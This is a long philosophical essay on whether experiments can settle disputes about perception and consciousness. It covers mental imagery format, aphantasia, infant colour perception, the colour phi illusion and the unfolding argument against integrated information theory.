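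French and Phillips seem right that there is no contradiction. Nothing in vision science implies that its classification of perceptual states is the only one, or the most fundamental. But if naive realists make exactly the same predictions as vision scientists about what people will say and do when they see or hallucinate a tree, they can't claim those results as evidence for their theory. They have to argue for it on other grounds, such as how experience seems to the person having it.

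Other critics say only that naive realism makes some findings hard to explain. In an example from Dan Cavedon-Taylor, you are enjoying a meal at your boss's house when she tells you that the meat is pigeon, and it begins to taste slimy and sour. He argues that this makes sense if taste is a representation, because a belief could then alter it, but not if taste is a direct relation to the meat. Finding such a change would count against naive realism if naive realists had reason to think it improbable. French and Phillips reply that the belief could change how the brain processes the signal, and so which features of the food you are in contact with, in which case naive realists have no reason to be surprised by the change.

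Buccella (2022), in *Perceptual science and the nature of perception*, questions whether vision science requires the representations that Burge finds in it. One of her examples is colour constancy, our ability to see a surface as the same colour in different light. A white ball in red light can have the same effect on the retina as a red ball in white light. One theory is that the visual system estimates the light and discounts it to recover the ball's real colour. Another is that it only tracks how the colours of neighbouring surfaces contrast, and any idea of the ball's real colour comes later, perhaps from judgement. Buccella reports that the two theories seem equally successful so far.

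Unlike the readings of Marr, these two theories describe different calculations, so an experiment might tell them apart. Researchers could show a surface with no neighbouring surfaces but with other clues to the lighting, such as a visible lamp. If the visual system estimates the light, people might still see the surface's colour as constant as the lighting changes. If it relies only on contrast between neighbouring surfaces, constancy should largely disappear, unless people work out the colour by reasoning. Naive realists could accept either result, because either calculation could be part of how the brain puts us in contact with the surface.

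## Can experiments tell mental pictures from mental descriptions?

Two people can agree about what a mental state represents, and about whether that depends on the surroundings, but still disagree about its format. Format is how the mind encodes content, which may be like a picture or like a sentence. For example, a photograph of a kitchen and a written inventory may both record that the kettle is to the left of the sink. In the photograph, the patch that stands for the kettle is to the left of the patch that stands for the sink, while the inventory has to use a word for "left".

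The longest argument about format concerns mental imagery. If someone asks how many windows your home has, you will probably picture each room and count. Everyone in this debate accepts that people have such experiences. The psychologist Stephen Kosslyn holds that the representation behind them is like a picture at least in preserving the distances between the parts of whatever you imagine. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn thought that imagining might well use the same sentence-like code as the rest of thinking and differ only in being about how things look.

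### Turning and scanning

If the representation is like a picture, people may have to turn it or scan across it, and that should take time. Shepard and Metzler (1971), in *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, showed eight adults 1,600 pairs of drawings. Each drawing showed ten cubes joined into an arm with three right-angled bends. Half of the pairs showed the same object, rotated by 0° to 180°. In the other half, the objects were mirror images, so people could not find the answer by spotting one distinctive feature.

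People took about one second to recognise that two objects were the same when both had the same orientation. Their times rose in a straight line as the angle between the objects grew, reaching four to six seconds at 180°, or roughly one second for every 60°. They all said they had imagined turning one object until it matched the other.

Half of the turns were in the plane of the page, like turning a photograph on a table. The other half were in depth, which changes the drawing's outline in complicated ways, but people took no longer to do them. This is a problem for the crudest picture theory, because someone with only a flat picture in the head should find turns in the plane much easier. Whatever people turned in their minds seems to have represented a solid object.

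*Visual Images Preserve Metric Spatial Information* (Kosslyn, Ball and Reiser, 1978) reports an experiment on how people scan mental images. Eleven students memorised a map of an island with seven places on it, including a hut, a well and a tree, until they could draw every location to within about six millimetres. They then imagined the map, focused on one place and heard a second place named. If the second place was on the map, they imagined a black speck flying straight to it and pressed a button when the speck arrived. The seven places gave 21 different distances, and the correlation between distance and average response time was 0.97.

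Perhaps people were instead running through a list in which places farther apart had more entries between them. To check this, Kosslyn and colleagues had other people imagine three letters on a line, and varied the distance to the target letter separately from the number of letters in between. Both affected response times independently. In a further experiment with the map, people said as quickly as possible whether the second place was on it, without having to consult their image. The correlation between distance and response time fell to 0.09, so distance seemed to matter only when people used the image.

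### Are people acting out what they know?

Pylyshyn (2002), in *Mental imagery*, gives another explanation. When someone asks you to imagine looking at a map, you use what you know about looking at real maps to simulate what would happen. You know that getting from one place to another takes longer when they are farther apart, so you take longer to imagine it. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning you can use it without being able to state it.

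The same thing happens if you imagine the whole *Minute Waltz*. If you finish in ten seconds, you have not done what was asked. You ought to take a minute because of the length of the waltz, not because of how the mind stores music. Similarly, if you imagine a yellow filter over a blue one, you may "see" green. But people who don't know how filters combine generally give the wrong colour, so the green comes from what you know about filters, not from a property of images.

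Pylyshyn's test is to change what people believe about the task. If the pattern of results changes to fit the new belief, the pattern probably doesn't come from the fixed structure of the imagery system. He and Liam Bannon showed people a map with lights, where one light went off at the same moment as another came on. People then imagined this map and pressed a button when they could "see" the next light. The distance between the lights didn't affect how long they took. Distance also had no effect when people had to focus on a second place and give the compass direction from there back to the first.

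Kosslyn's main experiment is open to the objection that people were just following instructions, because they were told to imagine a speck flying across the map. Another group heard nothing about a speck or about scanning. They zoomed in on the first place until the rest of the map was out of view, and only had to "see" the second place before they responded. The correlation between distance and response time was still 0.89. So people were not merely obeying an instruction to imagine travel, although they could still have been simulating a shift of gaze.

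Kosslyn's side can also explain Pylyshyn's results. Perhaps the participants worked out the compass directions without using their images, as people did when the correlation was 0.09. Each side can therefore explain the other's findings by adding an assumption about what the participants were doing.

Borst and Kosslyn (2008) later found a more detailed similarity between looking and imagining. The rates at which people scanned visible displays were highly correlated with the rates at which they scanned mental images. To explain this, Pylyshyn would have to say that people tacitly know something about how fast they look. That isn't absurd, since he counts skills such as estimating when a moving object will arrive as tacit knowledge. But if people know this much about seeing, they could use that knowledge to reproduce almost any feature of seeing when they imagine, so further similarities would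 hardly count against him.

Kosslyn, Thompson and Ganis (2002) replied that tacit knowledge is at best an incomplete explanation, and that it is unclear what sort of theory Pylyshyn has in mind. Pylyshyn more or less admits the second point. He says he doesn't believe, "in my heart of hearts", that imagery is just like other reasoning, but he defends that view as a starting point because he thinks nobody has yet said what the difference is.

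### The same behaviour from either format

The psychologist John Anderson thought that both sides were asking too much of this kind of experiment. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argues that behaviour never tests a representation alone. It tests a representation together with the processes that use it, so a theorist can make up for a change in one by changing the other. The argument has five steps:

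1. Take any picture theory. Besides the pictures themselves, it needs a process *E* that encodes a stimulus as a picture, a process *T* that transforms one picture into another, and a process *D* that produces a response.
2. Suppose that a rule *f* translates every picture into a description without losing any distinction the theory relies on, and that the reverse rule *f*<sup>−1</sup> translates it back.
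3. Now build a description theory. Its encoding process does *E* and then *f*. Its transforming process does *f*<sup>−1</sup>, then *T*, then *f*. Its responding process does *f*<sup>−1</sup> and then *D*.
4. Each translation cancels the one before it, which leaves *E*, then *T*, then *D*. Every stimulus therefore leads to the same response as in the picture theory.
5. If each step also takes the same time in both theories, the response times are the same as well.

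Anderson turns descriptions back into pictures only to prove that a matching process exists. This step may seem like a trick, but the description theory can often do without it, because there is often a simpler matching process. For example, suppose a person imagines turning a tilted letter upright. On the picture theory, the mind redraws a grid of dots with a slightly different tilt each time. A description could list the letter's lines and angles and include one number for its tilt, which the matching process changes a little at a time.

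Kosslyn's map works in the same way. Imagine a picture system with a mark for each place and a point of focus that moves across the picture at 10 centimetres per second. A list system stores only how far east and north each place is, in centimetres: hut (2, 3), well (5, 7) and tree (14, 8). To get from the hut to the well, the list system subtracts the coordinates to get 3 and 4, calculates the distance as √(3² + 4²) = 5 centimetres, and pauses for a tenth of a second per centimetre. Both systems need another 0.9 seconds to process the word and press the button.

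| Journey | Distance | Picture system | List system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hut to well | 5 cm | 0.5 s moving + 0.9 s = 1.4 s | 0.5 s pause + 0.9 s = 1.4 s |
| Well to tree | 9.1 cm | 0.9 s moving + 0.9 s = 1.8 s | 0.9 s pause + 0.9 s = 1.8 s |
| Hut to tree | 13 cm | 1.3 s moving + 0.9 s = 2.2 s | 1.3 s pause + 0.9 s = 2.2 s |

Response times can't distinguish these systems, however many people you test. Both can also produce Pylyshyn's results. In his experiment with the lights, the picture system's point of focus could jump instead of moving steadily, and the list system could leave out the pause. So the likelihood ratio for these two complete systems is 1 whether or not distance affects people's times.

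### Is the pause cheating?

An obvious objection is that nothing about a list of coordinates requires a pause, so the pause is there only to imitate scanning. Kosslyn and James Pomerantz had already objected on similar grounds to explanations of mental rotation based on descriptions. People take longer to rotate something in their minds by 180° than by 45°. Kosslyn and Pomerantz argued that rotating a description by 180° should be especially easy, because you only need to reverse relations such as left and right.

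Anderson answers that the picture theory needs an equally arbitrary assumption. A computer can redraw a grid of dots at 180° as quickly as at 10°, so the grid doesn't explain why people turn a mental image in small steps. The computer can also look up any cell of the grid without passing through the cells in between.

This is true of a picture in a computer's memory, but not of every picture. If you slide a coin across a paper map, it has to pass through the places in between. A picture theory could therefore explain the delay if the brain physically laid out the picture and something had to travel across it. Pylyshyn makes the same point against Kosslyn, arguing that a merely "functional" space can have whatever properties a theorist wants, so the theory can't explain anything unless it is about a literal layout in the brain.

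Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, argued that Anderson's theorem does not support his conclusion. Even if a description theory can account for the data, we need not find it as credible as the picture theory. Likelihood ratios support this reply. Before the experiment, a description theorist could have assumed a pause that grew with distance, one that shrank, or none at all. Suppose that, averaged over all the processes you find plausible, the pause has a 30% chance of growing with distance if people use descriptions and a 90% chance if they use pictures. A pause that grows with distance then favours pictures by 3 to 1, even though one description theory predicts it perfectly.

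But Anderson can dispute the 90%. If a picture system could just as easily jump, the figure might be 50%, and the ratio would fall to about 1.7. So the experiments still have some value despite his theorem, but the dispute becomes one about which processes are plausible, and people's intuitions about that differ.

Anderson considers two ways to narrow the choice. A single code for everything would be simpler, but several codes would be more efficient, because a code designed for spatial information makes spatial calculations faster. He finds the efficiency argument quite compelling. Neither argument would show that the code for visual information is a picture.

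He allowed one exception. He did not expect anyone to open up the brain and find a grid of activity in the shape of the object a person was imagining, but he thought that if someone did, it would be unreasonable to doubt that the brain used such a grid.

### Patterns on the visual cortex

Experiments have, in a way, distinguished mental pictures from mental descriptions. Early visual cortex is the part of the cortex that first receives signals from the eyes. Neighbouring neurons there respond to neighbouring points in the visual field, so when you look at a cross, the active neurons form a rather distorted cross. *Uncovering the Role of the Early Visual Cortex in Visual Mental Imagery* (Dijkstra, 2024) describes a 2004 experiment in which people either saw or imagined a bow-tie shape. Imagining it horizontally activated the area that represents the horizontal line through the centre of vision,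 and imagining it vertically activated the area for the vertical line.

Other researchers have trained computer programs on brain activity from people looking at letters, objects, shapes or striped patterns. The programs could then identify which one a person was imagining. One group measured how early visual cortex responds to simple patches of stripes, then used those responses to work out which artwork a person was imagining. Using brain responses to seen images to identify imagined ones works only if seeing a thing and imagining it produce similar patterns of activity.

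Not every study found activity in early visual cortex during imagery, and some people can still form images after damage to it. Dijkstra thinks that the area represents fine detail, which many images lack. In one study, most people asked to imagine someone knocking a ball off a table did not imagine basic details such as the ball's colour. Averaging trials can also hide a signal that was there on each one, if the position and size of the image vary between trials.

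This explanation is sensible, but researchers could use it to excuse any failure to find the activity unless they measure detail separately. Dijkstra suggests careful tests of patients with damage to early visual cortex. If these patients can form images but not finely detailed ones, the explanation will have passed a test it could have failed.

These findings would probably have surprised Anderson, but they did not persuade Pylyshyn (2003). He asked why, if the visual system is scanning a display on the cortex, the effects of distance and size should disappear when people don't expect them in the imagined situation. He also argued that activity in visual areas doesn't show that people think by inspecting it. Similarly, a library's books may be shelved alphabetically, but their order won't affect how long you take to find one if you always use the computer catalogue.

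Kosslyn's group had some evidence that activity in early visual cortex contributes to imagery. In 1999 they used magnetic pulses to disrupt the area, and people became slower at comparing striped patterns they were imagining. But the same slowing would occur if the area stored information that other areas used without relying on how it was laid out in the cortex.

One could test the layout more directly by using its distortions. The cortical map gives far more space to the centre of the visual field than to the edges, so two equal distances on an imagined map can cover unequal distances on the cortex. If scanning requires something to travel across the cortex, the longer cortical distance should take longer to scan. A picture theorist could add a process that corrects for the distortion, as Anderson would expect, but the theory would then lose the feature that seemed to explain scanning times.

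### People who report no images

Some people say they have never had a mental image. The neurologist Adam Zeman and his colleagues named this condition aphantasia in 2015, and Scientific American reports that about 20,000 people have since contacted him about their own imagery. About 4% of people have aphantasia, according to *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation*.

Researchers mostly use questionnaires to identify people with aphantasia, but other measures make it less likely that these people just describe ordinary imagery more cautiously. Most people's pupils shrink a little when they imagine something bright. *Missing images* notes that this response is weaker in people with aphantasia, and that trying to imagine something also has less effect on what they perceive next.

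People with aphantasia still do well at many tasks that seemed to require imagery. They can say whether strawberries or cherries are the darker red, and Dijkstra notes that their mental rotation and visual working memory are largely unaffected. Kosslyn and colleagues claimed in 1978 that the picture-like image people *experience* has a function in thinking and is not a by-product. These results are a reason to consider the representation and the experience separately, because the representation may have that function whether or not anyone experiences it. If so, rotation times are evidence only about the representation.

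Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Imageless imagery in aphantasia revealed by early visual cortex decoding*, scanned people with aphantasia, who report no mental images, and people without it while they tried to imagine things. From activity in early visual cortex, which may produce images, the researchers could tell what a person was trying to imagine equally well in both groups. *Mind blindness decoded* (2025), an announcement from UNSW, where some of the researchers work, described people with aphantasia as having unconscious images.

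The other main result makes that description doubtful. In people with ordinary imagery, a program trained on brain activity during seeing could also identify what they imagined. In people with aphantasia, "we saw no cross-decoding", Joel Pearson, one of the researchers, told Live Science (*People who can't 'see with their mind's eye' have different wiring*). Successful decoding shows only that brain activity differs reliably according to what the person tries to imagine. It would succeed even if the area contained an arbitrary label for each thing. The failure of cross-decoding suggests that whatever the area contained in people with aphantasia was not much like what it contains during seeing.

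There are other reasons for caution. PsyPost's *Neuroscientists detect decodable imagery signals in brains of people with aphantasia* points out that the sample of participants was small and that the researchers did not track their eye movements. If participants moved their eyes differently for different items, those movements alone could have made the activity decodable.

*Sensory representations in primary visual cortex are not sufficient for subjective imagery* reports a different result. Blindfolded people heard evocative sounds, and on some trials they also tried to picture what they heard. In people with aphantasia, decoding was at chance when they tried to form an image but succeeded when they just listened. The two studies' results differ for deliberate attempts, though the tasks were also quite different. Both indicate that early visual cortex can carry information about something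 absent without the person experiencing an image of it. *Working memory signals in early visual cortex* supports this with a memory task, in which researchers could reconstruct a remembered pattern as well for people with weak imagery as for people with strong imagery.

### No imagery or unconscious imagery?

These results led researchers to distinguish between having no imagery and having unconscious imagery, because a person who reports no images may be in either situation. *Beyond self-report* compares unconscious imagery to blindsight. Chang and colleagues' findings seemed to favour unconscious imagery, but Scholz, Monzel and Liu (2025) replied in *Absence of shared representation in the visual cortex challenges unconscious imagery* that the activity should not count as imagery of any kind, because it lacks imagery's usual resemblance to perception.

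Part of this disagreement is about what "imagery" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery* separates three things that people call imagery: the experience, a picture-like representation that might cause it, and any kind of representation that causes it. Unconscious imagery is a contradiction in the first sense but at least possible in the other two, because the representation might sometimes occur without causing the experience.

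If we stop using the word "imagery", following Chalmers's method, experimenters can still answer a two-part question. When people with aphantasia think about how something looks, do their brains produce a representation similar to the one that seeing it would produce, and does that representation have any effect? Chang and colleagues did not find this similarity, which is evidence against the first part. Answering the second part requires a behavioural test.

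Aphantasia Network summarises a study with 151 participants. In one task, a cue was meant to bring an image to mind automatically, without any instruction to imagine, and the researchers measured its effect on people's responses to a pattern that followed. In a second task, people deliberately formed an image. Those with ordinary imagery showed the effect in both tasks, and those with aphantasia showed it in neither, as one would expect if they had no images at all. Someone who believes in unconscious images can say that these are too weak to affect the response, but then needs to find another task in which they make a difference.

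The term "aphantasia" may also cover the lack of more than one ability. Phillips, in *Aphantasia reimagined*, distinguishes imagery of how objects look, such as their colour and texture, from imagery of where things are and how they are arranged. Someone who lacked only the first could rotate shapes normally and truthfully deny seeing anything, and unconscious pictures would not be needed to explain this. Unlike the simple idea of unconscious imagery, this proposal predicts that such people should do worse on tasks that depend on visual appearance than on tasks that depend on layout. The question about strawberries and cherries is a poor test because people can know the answer as a fact. Matching the exact shade of a familiar object would be a better one.

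Dijkstra offers another explanation, that activity in early visual cortex may be necessary for detailed imagery but not sufficient, because frontal and parietal areas must use it, as higher-order theories would suggest. One brain-imaging study found that visual areas worked normally in aphantasia but were disconnected from frontal and parietal areas. This fits well with the idea that people with aphantasia have unconscious imagery, but less well with Chang and colleagues' result, in which the visual activity itself was different.

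None of this settles whether ordinary mental images are pictures. An image that resembles what seeing produces is a picture only if seeing produces pictures, and Anderson pointed out in 1978 that those who thought images were descriptions thought perception produced descriptions too.

### Can infants see colours without concepts?

In *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking* (2023), Block argues that perception has a picture-like format and does not use concepts. By a concept he means a representation that people can use in thinking and reasoning, such as the concept of blue you use when you judge that both of your neighbours' cars are blue. His argument does not start from response times.

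Adults have colour concepts, so it is hard to know whether they use them in seeing. Block therefore turns to infants. Alice Skelton and colleagues (2017) showed infants aged four to six months one colour until it was familiar, then showed it beside another. The infants looked longer at the new colour if it came from a different category, such as green after blue, but not if it was another shade in the same category. So they seem to see colours in categories.

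But infants of this age hardly seem to use colour when they think about objects. Teresa Wilcox (1999) showed infants a ball going behind a screen and a differently coloured ball coming out the other side. The screen was too narrow to hide both balls, so an infant who inferred that there were two should have looked longer. Infants inferred two objects from a change of shape by four and a half months, but from a change of colour only at about eleven and a half months.

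Block concludes that infants between about six and eleven months see colour categories without having colour concepts. If adults see colours with the same system, their colour perception probably doesn't use concepts either.

One reply is that an infant can have a concept and not use it. Wilcox and a colleague later showed infants of nine and a half months events in which an object's colour predicted what it would do: green objects pounded and red ones poured. The infants then used colour to tell how many objects there were. A few short demonstrations seem more likely to draw attention to a concept that infants already have than to create one, though Block can say that the events taught them something new.

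Anderson's point applies here too. The infants' looking depends on both how they represent colour and how they keep track of objects. The tracking process might ignore colour because lighting makes colour unreliable. If so, infants with colour concepts would behave just like infants without them.

Another reply is that Skelton's infants already have colour concepts if, as some philosophers hold, any representation that sorts things into categories is a concept. Block's opponents who use this definition may agree with him about everything the infants can do. They disagree with him about more than the word "concept" only if they think the categories infants see are available for reasoning.

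Finally, even if infants see colours without concepts, adults may see them with concepts if learning colour words changes how vision works. Adaptation, which researchers use as a marker of perception, could show that adults perceive colour categories, but not whether concepts play a part in that perception.

A better experiment would give infants a reason to use colour in a task other than tracking objects. They might learn that several toys in one shade of blue squeak, then see two new toys, one a different blue and one a green equally far from the original shade. If they expected only the blue toy to squeak, they would be using the category to draw a conclusion, which would count against Block's claim that infants of this age have no colour concepts. If they expected the same of both toys, that would support his claim with evidence that doesn't depend on how infants keep track of objects.

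## Are there distinctions that no experiment could test?

People who disagree about infants' colour concepts can describe a better experiment. For a few other distinctions, philosophers and scientists have argued that no experiment could decide between the two sides, because both would predict the same results. One well-known argument of this kind starts from two coloured spots.

### When did the spot change colour?

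If a spot of light flashes and another flashes nearby a moment later, people see a single spot move from one place to the other. The philosopher Nelson Goodman asked the psychologist Paul Kolers what would happen if the spots had different colours. Kolers and Michael von Grünau tried it in 1976. People said that the spot started out red and abruptly turned green about halfway across, and they could use a pointer to mark where it changed. Psychologists call this illusion colour phi.

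No spot moved, and the brain has no information that green is coming until the second spot flashes. So it must add the movement and the colour change after that flash, yet people say they saw the spot turn green on its way to the second position.

In 1992 Dennett and Kinsbourne described two ways this could happen. On the Stalinesque account, named after Stalin's show trials, the brain holds back the red spot until the green one arrives, inserts the movement, and only then produces an experience, which the person remembers correctly. On the Orwellian account, named after the rewriting of history in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, the person experiences a still red spot and then a still green one, and a fraction of a second later a false memory of movement replaces the true one.

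The distinction is easy to draw over longer periods. If surgeons altered your brain on Monday so that you remembered a woman in a hat at Sunday's party, everyone would agree that you did not see her there. Dennett and Kinsbourne argue that when the whole episode takes a fraction of a second, nothing could settle whether you saw something or only remember seeing it.

Dennett and Kinsbourne consider an obvious test, though they did not run it, in which people press a button as soon as they experience a red spot. They expect people to respond just as quickly when a green spot follows 200 milliseconds later as when none does. This would seem to favour the Orwellian account, because it suggests that the brain did not delay the experience of the red spot. But a Stalinesque theorist can say that the brain started the button press unconsciously, before the edited experience occurred. Asking people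 doesn't help either, since on both accounts they will sincerely say that they saw the spot move.

Masking raises the same problem. People may deny seeing a masked stimulus but still guess better than chance whether it was there. Perhaps they never experienced it and used unconscious information, or perhaps they experienced it and forgot it at once. Supporters of the two accounts can agree about when and where the brain processes the stimulus, and disagree only about whether that processing counts as experience. Dennett and Kinsbourne call this "a difference that makes no difference".

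### Is there a moment when experience begins?

Several commentators accused Dennett and Kinsbourne of verificationism, which here means inferring that there is no fact about something because nobody could check it. Block's dinosaur example suggests that this inference is a poor one. But Dennett and Kinsbourne's reply, *Escape from the Cartesian Theater* (1992), gave an argument that does not rely on it.

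The question of whether the brain edits before or after experience begins has an answer only if experience begins at a fairly exact moment. The brain works out colour, shape and movement in different places and at different times, and it doesn't then bring all the results together in one place for someone to look at. So there may be no exact moment when experience begins.

They compare this to the British Empire in the War of 1812. British representatives signed a truce in Belgium on 24 December 1814, but British troops who had not heard about it fought at New Orleans two weeks later. Each official learned of the truce at a definite time, but the best answer to when the Empire learned of it is "between 24 December and the middle of January". The Empire was real, and historians are not missing a fact that would give a more exact date.

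One commentator, Clark, replied that scientists might still discover a property that makes a content conscious and has a sharp onset. Dennett and Kinsbourne doubted that anyone could justify choosing such a property. Suppose a content becomes conscious when it joins the dominant activity in the cortex. A masked shape might join it briefly and then fade. If it stayed long enough, the person experienced the shape and forgot it, and otherwise they never experienced it, but nothing determines how long is enough.

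Ignition, the sudden burst of activity in GNWT, looks like the kind of property Clark had in mind. Researchers could justify choosing it by showing that it occurs when everyone agrees that a person saw something, and not when everyone agrees that they did not. They could then test whether the brain inserts the movement before or after ignition. The test would depend on the auxiliary assumption that ignition also marks the start of experience in disputed cases, but many existing experiments on consciousness depend on it too.

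Dennett and Kinsbourne still have a good reply, which is that the agreed cases might not fix the moment precisely enough. If one brain signal appears 150 milliseconds after every stimulus that people see and another appears after 300, both will fit the agreed cases, but they could support opposite conclusions about colour phi. A theory of consciousness might give a reason to prefer one signal, but the conclusion would then be only as reliable as that theory.

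Keuninckx and Cleeremans (2021), in *The color phi phenomenon*, showed that a large network of randomly connected artificial neurons could produce the colour phi illusion without being trained to. They suggest that the illusion may be a side effect of processing that takes time, and may have nothing to do with consciousness as such. If so, the brain doesn't need a special mechanism for removing or fabricating information to produce it.

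But the models don't show when an experience begins. One of Keuninckx and Cleeremans's smaller networks could respond to two stimuli in the wrong order. They counted a stimulus as perceived once an output passed 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. They call this threshold arbitrary, but defend it by saying that later stages of the brain might respond in an all-or-nothing way. A different threshold would change when perception begins without changing anything in this network. Dennett and Kinsbourne say something very close to this about the brain.

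### Cues that come after the stimulus

Claire Sergent's experiment with late cues and faint striped patches bears on the same question. The cues may have created an experience after the patch had gone, or only kept an earlier experience from being forgotten.

In *Retrospective Attention Gates Discrete Conscious Access to Past Sensory Stimuli*, Thibault, van den Berg and colleagues (2016) tried to distinguish between these possibilities. People adjusted a line or pattern to match a patch's orientation, and a statistical model estimated how often they were guessing and how precise their other answers were. Late cues mainly reduced the guessing. The researchers took this to mean that people consciously saw the patch more often, rather than remembering it more precisely.

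But people can also forget some patches completely, and a cue that prevents this will reduce guessing too. *Retrospective Attention Interacts with Stimulus Strength to Shape Working Memory Performance* raises a related doubt, that the cues came early enough to have acted on iconic memory, working memory or both.

In *Consciously detecting and recognizing a past visual word*, people saw a written word that a mask quickly covered, and then heard a spoken word. When the two words were related in meaning, people were better at identifying the written word and detecting that a word had appeared. They also rated it as more visible, but were no better at saying whether it was in capitals.

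The researchers had derived this from GNWT. They reasoned that a word's meaning could survive the mask unconsciously, and that the spoken word could then make that meaning conscious without the visual details. An Orwellian theorist can say that people experienced the whole word and that the mask erased their memory of everything except its meaning. That is possible, since people often remember what a sentence meant and forget its exact words. But it requires an additional assumption, so the result seems to favour late experience slightly.

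Szaszkó, Stolte and colleagues (2024) found in *New Evidence for Retrospectively Cued Perception* that late cues affect whether people detect faint targets even when the cue does not prompt them to respond. They interpret this as evidence of continuity between perception and memory. That interpretation would suit Dennett and Kinsbourne, because the two accounts they compare differ only if there is a boundary between perception and memory. Someone who believes in a sharp boundary could still say that the cue affects processes on both sides of it.

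### Two networks that behave alike

Dennett and Kinsbourne compare two descriptions of one brain, whereas Adrien Doerig and three colleagues (2019) compare two systems that differ inside but behave the same way. They direct their unfolding argument at IIT and other theories that make consciousness depend on how the parts of a system affect one another. One of these is recurrent processing theory, according to which we consciously see something when later visual areas send signals back to earlier ones.

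A unit with feedback, meaning that it uses its own previous state, can track whether a light has flashed an odd or an even number of times. Each flash switches it from "even" to "odd" or back. If it starts at "even" and the light flashes, stays dark and flashes again, its outputs are "odd", "odd" and "even".

Three separate units in a row can do the same job without feedback. The first handles the first moment and passes its answer to the second, which handles the second moment and passes its answer to the third. The answers are again "odd", "odd" and "even", but no signal returns to a unit that has already sent one. Replacing each use of a unit with a fresh copy is called unfolding.

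Larger networks need many more copies, but Hoel (2026), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, explains that the argument rests on a general mathematical result, the universal approximation theorem. It implies that a network without feedback can match the outputs of one with feedback as closely as you like. A network with feedback may have a high phi, IIT's measure of consciousness, but its unfolded twin has a phi of zero. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

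1. Experiments on consciousness ultimately rely on what people or other systems report and do.
2. For any network with feedback, there could be one without feedback that gives the same outputs for the same inputs.
3. So no experiment that relies on reports and behaviour could tell which of the two is conscious.
4. Looking inside them doesn't help, because we can't assume in advance which inner workings indicate consciousness. That is what the experiments were supposed to discover.

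Doerig and his colleagues conclude that these theories are false if their supporters accept that the unfolded network is conscious, and unscientific if they deny it, because no evidence could support the denial.

In his argument about mental pictures and descriptions, Anderson also matched the behaviour of two systems, but he allowed that looking inside the brain might settle the matter. The fourth step above rules this out, because looking inside would show whether there is feedback, which nobody disputes, but not whether the feedback matters.

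Experiments on human brains can still be useful. Suppose one theorist says that consciousness consists in feedback, and another says that it consists in performing some function, which human brains happen to perform by means of feedback. If researchers blocked the feedback and people went on seeing and reporting normally, the result would count against both views. If the reports stopped, both theorists could say they expected it. Either way, the likelihood ratio between their views is 1. It is also 1 if an engineer builds the unfolded network and it outputs the claim that it is conscious, because both theorists knew it would.

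Experiments can test whether feedback accompanies consciousness in people, and they can refute specific predictions, as Cogitate did with IIT's prediction of sustained synchrony. The unfolding argument shows at most that experiments can't test whether feedback is essential to consciousness.

### Are the networks really equivalent?

Marius Usher (2021) denies that the two networks would behave alike in every way that matters. He argues that the mathematics covers fixed relations between inputs and outputs, but not how responses develop over time or how a network reacts to damage. In the flash-counting example, permanent damage to the single unit spoils every answer, while damage to the second of the three units leaves the first answer intact. A magnetic pulse to a brain could likewise have different effects from a pulse to its unfolded counterpart.

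This is true, but it helps IIT less than it seems to. The networks' different reactions to damage show that their structures differ, which we already knew. The reactions would be evidence about consciousness only if we had some other reason to think that structure matters to consciousness.

Learning may be a bigger problem for the argument. Hoel cites a proof by O'Reilly-Shah and colleagues that a fixed network without feedback cannot stand in for every feedback network whose connections keep changing as it learns, as connections in human brains do. But Hoel points out that the proof does not show whether the feedback or the learning makes the difference. A critic could also try unfolding the learning by having each copy pass on the current strength of every connection along with its answer. It is not obvious why this would fail in an experiment of limited length.

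IIT's defenders mostly reject the first step. Naotsugu Tsuchiya and two colleagues replied in 2020 that the argument assumes a kind of behaviourism. You don't learn that you are conscious by observing your own behaviour. IIT therefore starts from experience itself and extends findings from human brains to other systems. Scientists often extend theories to things they can't check directly, as when astronomers apply physics tested elsewhere to the inside of a black hole.

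Michael Herzog, Aaron Schurger and Doerig answered in 2022 that one person's experience becomes evidence for others only through reports and other measurements. They also think that IIT undermines its own starting point. If the unfolded network would describe a rich, unified experience while having none, the same descriptions can occur with or without experience. They therefore question why we should trust our own descriptions, on which IIT is built.

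The second point is less damaging than it sounds. A recording can say "I am in pain" without making people's complaints of pain unreliable, because the words have different causes. The defenders have more difficulty extending the theory. Human experiments fit the claim that feedback is essential and the claim that function is essential equally well, so they don't favor either one. IIT's supporters need to show that their theory is simpler, or that it explains more about what experience is like. They offer such arguments, but people who don't accept IIT's account of the essential features of experience have little reason to be persuaded by them.

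### Predictions and inferences

Johannes Kleiner and Erik Hoel (2021) turned the unfolding argument into a problem for theories of consciousness in general. In their scheme, which Hoel's later paper restates, a test compares two functions. One is the theory's prediction, which goes from data about a system's inner workings to an experience. The other is the experimenter's inference, which goes from reports or behaviour to an experience:

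*pred*: *O* → *E*

*inf*: *O* → *E*

Here *O* is the set of possible observations and *E* the set of possible experiences. If a theory predicts from a brain scan that someone is seeing red, and the person says "I see red", the prediction agrees with the inference from the person's report.

If the two can vary independently, we could replace the person with a system that gives all the same reports but works so differently that the theory predicts a different experience in every case. Every prediction would then conflict with the experience inferred from the reports, so Kleiner and Hoel say that the theory is already false. Such substitutions include unfolding the system and replacing it with an enormous table that lists an output for every input.

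The opposite problem arises if a theory's predictions can never differ from the experimenter's inferences. A theory that equates being conscious with behaving as if one were conscious can't fail a test, because its prediction only repeats what the experimenter inferred from the behaviour. A good theory has to avoid both problems, and Hoel thinks very few do.

Hoel argues that substitution also threatens theories based on function, which Doerig and his colleagues had hoped would be safe, because one can substitute one program for another. For anything a computer can calculate, there is a shortest program that calculates it. If a theory's verdict on the shortest program differs from its verdict on some longer program with the same outputs, the substitution refutes the theory. If the verdict is the same for every such program, it depends only on inputs and outputs, and Hoel calls the theory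 trivial.

The claim that a substitution *refutes* a theory seems too strong. A fake thermometer built to always show 20°C will show 20°C in a freezer, but that reading is no evidence against the physics of heat, because the maker guaranteed it in advance. An engineer who copies a person's reports guarantees them in the same way. The copy will say "I see red" whether or not the theory is right that it sees nothing, so its report is no evidence against the theory unless we also assume that such reports are reliable in a system built to reproduce them. The theory's supporters will deny that assumption.

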